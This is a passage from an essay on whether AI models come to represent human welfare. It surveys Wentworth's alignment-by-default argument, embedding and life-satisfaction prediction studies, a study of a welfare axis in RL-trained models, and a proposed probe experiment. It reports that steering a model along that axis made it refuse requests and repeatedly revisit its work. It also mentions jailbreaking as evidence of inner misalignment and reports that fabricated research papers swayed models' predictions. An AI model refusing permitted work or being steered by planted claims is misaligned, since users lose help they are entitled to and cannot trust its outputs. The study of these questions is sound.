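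Human values are also broader than welfare, since people can value a rainforest above their own promotion. Even a learner with a perfect variable for what someone values would need to pick out the part that concerns that person's own good. *World-Model Interpretability* predicts that "what this agent values" will appear in any world model that includes other agents, but allows that people may be too incoherent for the phrase to refer to anything definite.

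### A narrow window

The second half of Wentworth's argument is about a system trained on data about what people want. Such data are only a proxy for human values, because they also reflect the collection process. A system that learns the proxy too well will model that process. But if the data are poor and the system already represents human values from earlier training, it could do well by using that representation in place of the proxy. It might then never learn to model the collection process, even though doing so would work better.

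For this to work, the data must be good enough for a system to identify human values but too poor for it to work out how people produced the data. Wentworth wrote that "this window may not even exist." He gave this part of the argument a 10 to 20 percent chance of working if a system had a simple representation of human values. He put the whole path's chance at about 10 percent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He thought the most likely failure was that people would keep whichever systems appeared to work.

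A rough calculation shows what the width of the window depends on. Suppose a learner is deciding between two explanations of its survey data: that the answers follow listed goods, and that they follow people's opinions of their lives. The explanations disagree only about lives like the baker's, which make up a fraction $p$ of the total, and there they are $d$ points apart. If the opinions explanation is right, and answers are scattered around it in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, each answer favors it on average by

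$$\frac{p\,d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in units of log probability. If one life in a hundred is like the baker's, with a gap of 4 points and a scatter of 2, this comes to 0.02. Suppose the learner starts out a thousand times more inclined toward listed goods, because it already has a variable for them. The opinions explanation catches up after about $\ln(1000)/0.02 \approx 345$ answers. If the scatter is twice as large, it takes about 1,400.

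Noisier data widen the window, as Wentworth supposed, and so does leaving out lives like the baker's. But language models are trained on far more than 1,400 remarks about how people's lives are going. On these assumptions, a learner would keep using listed goods only if its initial preference for them were much stronger or exceptions were much rarer.

### Later criticism

Wentworth's research has progressed, but it hasn't answered this question. In *The Plan*, an update from the end of 2025, he describes natural latents as the first mathematical piece of a future theory of abstraction. He distinguishes two ways to continue. One is to study physical systems, such as gases, to learn which summaries suit them. The other is to study trained networks to learn how they come to represent patterns in the world, and he calls this direction much more wide open. Anyone looking for a welfare variable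 in a network needs the second kind of result.

A commenter on the update objects that some abstractions, such as "love" and "humor", depend on the kind of mind that uses them, and may come naturally to people but not to AI systems. A defender could reply that a learner can represent how love affects people without being able to love, just as a physiologist can represent what echolocation does for bats. The objection is harder to answer for unfamiliar cases. A person can imagine having a new kind of experience and notice how they react, while a learner with a different kind of mind has to extrapolate from what people did before. Another commenter doubts that a mind's values are separate enough from its understanding for anyone to locate them.

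The wider debate about alignment by default has mostly been about how AI systems behave. The blogger agarriga argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that language models are already basically trying to do what people intend. A February 2026 LessWrong post takes the other side in its title, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do things that its developers trained it to refuse. Neither side's evidence bears much on how a model represents welfare, because an assistant could sincerely try to help the baker and still take the baker's word for how things are going.

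### One direction in an embedding

Experiments on language models provide some more direct evidence. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) asks whether models learn a concept of human wellbeing without anyone teaching it to them. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model uses to represent a piece of text. The researchers found the first principal component of the embeddings of thousands of short scenarios, the direction along which those embeddings vary most. They then used labeled examples to identify which end of this direction was the pleasant one.

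The test was to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. In one pair, someone eats either an apple that looked sweet but turns out to be sour, or a laundry detergent pod that looked sweet. With an embedding model from OpenAI, the single direction was correct 73.9 percent of the time. BERT-large, an older language model, scored 74.6 percent after training on all the labeled examples. With 300 directions instead of one, the best result rose to 81.8 percent.

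The 73.9 percent was an unusually good result. The first component's average score across prompts and model sizes was between about 53 and 63 percent, depending on the model family and the method of comparison, and guessing would score 50. Freire and colleagues also point out that the choice of scenarios was a kind of supervision. Their dataset consists of events that differ in pleasantness, so we would expect pleasantness to be one of the main ways the embeddings differ.

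The labels are human judgments as well. Crowdworkers wrote and ranked the scenarios from the perspective of a typical person in the United States, and other workers removed sets of scenarios on which people substantially disagreed. This makes sense for a benchmark, but it excludes many of the cases that could separate the theories. Eating detergent, for example, cannot separate them, because it is unpleasant, unwanted and unhealthy, and anyone who did it would say so. The direction might therefore represent pleasure, what people want, or what Americans say about pleasant events. The experiment also does not show that the model uses this direction when it predicts anything else.

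### Simulating 64,000 answers

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to predict how satisfied people said they were with life, from 0 to 10. They used 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, and gave the models details about each person, such as age, income, health, education and how free the person felt.

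The language models' predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average. A linear regression, which the researchers fitted to 80 percent of the respondents and tested on the rest, was off by 1.37. The comparison favors the regression, since nobody trained the language models on the survey answers, and the models were GPT-4o mini and others of its generation, so newer ones may do better. Even if they do, accuracy at this task is no sign of a separate concept of welfare, because the regression achieves it with only a list of weights that produce a predicted report, and contains nothing else that could represent welfare.

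The models' mistakes don't clearly show that they represent welfare separately from reported satisfaction. Three of the four gave education much more weight than the survey answers supported. Perhaps they represented knowledge as good for people whether or not it made them more satisfied, as some objective list theorists do. But all four gave too little weight to income and to how free people felt, though autonomy is on some of the same lists. They also exaggerated the effects of unemployment and poor health. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the models follow associations in text. People write about education as a mark of success, so a model links it with satisfaction.

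They tested this by giving the models fabricated research papers about variables that couldn't have any real link to life satisfaction. For example, the papers reported that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with their lives and people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then described people with traits that fell between the two in meaning, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. Three models' predictions shifted gradually from one end of the range to the other, although the papers never mentioned these intermediate traits. When the papers reversed the two effects, the predictions reversed too. The predictions of the fourth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shifted in the same direction, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

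This shows that the models extend a pattern to things with similar descriptions, which is often a sensible way to deal with something new. They may still have a concept of welfare, since someone who had one might also trust a research paper about unicorns. But by extending patterns this way, a model could depart from people's actual reports without tracking anything deeper than the reports.

The models also understated differences between countries. Adjusted for people's circumstances, reported satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, with Mexico and Colombia near the top and Ethiopia and Zimbabwe near the bottom. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the American level. A hedonist could suggest that people in some countries give higher answers than their feelings warrant, and that the models' predictions were closer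 to people's actual welfare because they didn't reflect this. The study can't rule that out, because it compared the predictions only with reports.

### A model's own goals

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) found a variable inside language models that they call welfare, though it isn't human welfare. They trained models to navigate mazes made of emoji, where reaching a ruler earned a reward and reaching a card index earned a punishment. They chose symbols without emotional associations, then compared the models' internal activity on the way to each.

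The two patterns were nearly opposite, like the ends of one axis. When the researchers pushed a model's activity toward the punished end during unrelated tasks, the model described itself more negatively, expressed self-doubt, refused requests and kept going back over its work. The same axis had these effects in models that had never been given a maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have used something already present in the models. The effects also persisted when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward.

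*How's it going?*, a summary by one of the researchers, defines "welfare" as how well or badly things are going for a system's goals, and states that the work makes no claim about experience. The axis also distinguishes a model's correct answers from its incorrect answers in mathematics and general knowledge, even among equally confident answers. It may therefore represent something closer to success at a task.

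The study is relevant to human welfare mainly as an example of what a learner can acquire. If a model has a general variable for whether its own goals are being met, it might use the same variable for the people it reads about, which would be very close to representing welfare as desire theorists define it. Nobody has shown that a model does this. Researchers would need to check whether the axis moves when a character in a story fails to get what they want, especially when the character doesn't know it.

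### A test that would separate the theories

None of these experiments used lives in which the theories disagree. A better experiment would start with a probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activity. Researchers could fit the probe on ordinary lives, where the choice of theory doesn't affect the labels. They could then take a story about a contented person and change one thing at a time, so that the person's welfare score falls under some theories but not others.

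| Change to the story | What falls |
|---|---|
| A humming refrigerator makes her evenings slightly unpleasant, but she never notices. | Pleasure |
| The team she passionately supports loses, and she never hears about it. | Desires met |
| She adopts harsher standards for her life but feels the same as before. | Life satisfaction and report |
| She forgets the history she learned at school, which she never cared about. | Listed goods |
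| She marks a lower number on the form out of modesty. | Report |

If the probe's reading fell only for the third and last changes, the model would seem to represent reports. If it fell only for the third change, the model would seem to represent the judgments behind the reports. If it fell for the lost match, the model would seem to represent whether she gets what she wants.

The researchers would need to rule out simpler explanations, such as the reading falling for any story that contains negative words like "loses" and "unpleasant". A control story could mention the defeat of a team she doesn't care about. They would also have to test whether the model uses the variable. If they raised it artificially and the model predicted a higher survey answer but no change in her sleep, temper or plans, the variable would probably be part of how the model predicts her report.

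A harder problem is that a language model learns what people say about others' lives as well as their own. If the reading fell when the baker's partner started stealing, the model might only be predicting that readers would feel sorry for the baker. The lost match is a better test, because many readers would say that a defeat she never hears about makes no difference to her. If the model predicted that answer and the reading fell anyway, it would be representing her unmet desire separately from anyone's opinion of her welfare. Even then, the model might have learned the idea from philosophers who defend the desire theory, so the researchers should repeat the test on a model trained on text without philosophy.

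No test of this kind could do the same for a bare objective list. To write the story about forgotten history, the researchers have to put knowledge on the list, which they can only do by relying on someone's judgment that it is good for people. If the reading falls, the model may be predicting that judgment. An objectivist can insist that knowledge would be good for her whatever anybody thought, but can't point to a case in which the model got this right and every human judge got it wrong.

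### Leaving the choice to users

A researcher who found separate variables for pleasure, met desires and satisfaction in one model would still have to decide which to call welfare. Much of the research on AI and human values avoids such decisions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a substitute. In practice, relying on preferences this way comes close to adopting a desire theory without arguing for it.

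*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) openly declines, on principle, to choose a theory of wellbeing. The paper, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. It favors a broad definition of flourishing and cites research in which the term covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. But it says that users and communities should decide what AI systems aim for, and that the systems shouldn't impose any particular conception of the good life. Otherwise, it warns, an AI could push people toward a narrow set of values in the name of benevolence.

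That is a reasonable policy for systems that serve people with very different views, and an objectivist could support it too, since a theory of what is good for people doesn't say who should be in charge of their lives. But it leaves open what the systems should represent. Laukkonen and colleagues want models that can reason about many human goods and the trade-offs between them, which requires weighting those goods. If the weights come from each user, the baker could ask for help in having honest partners, and a system that knew about the theft could say that this goal isn't being met. But the woman who no longer wants to be a doctor might choose goals she has already met, and the system would have no unmet goal to point out.
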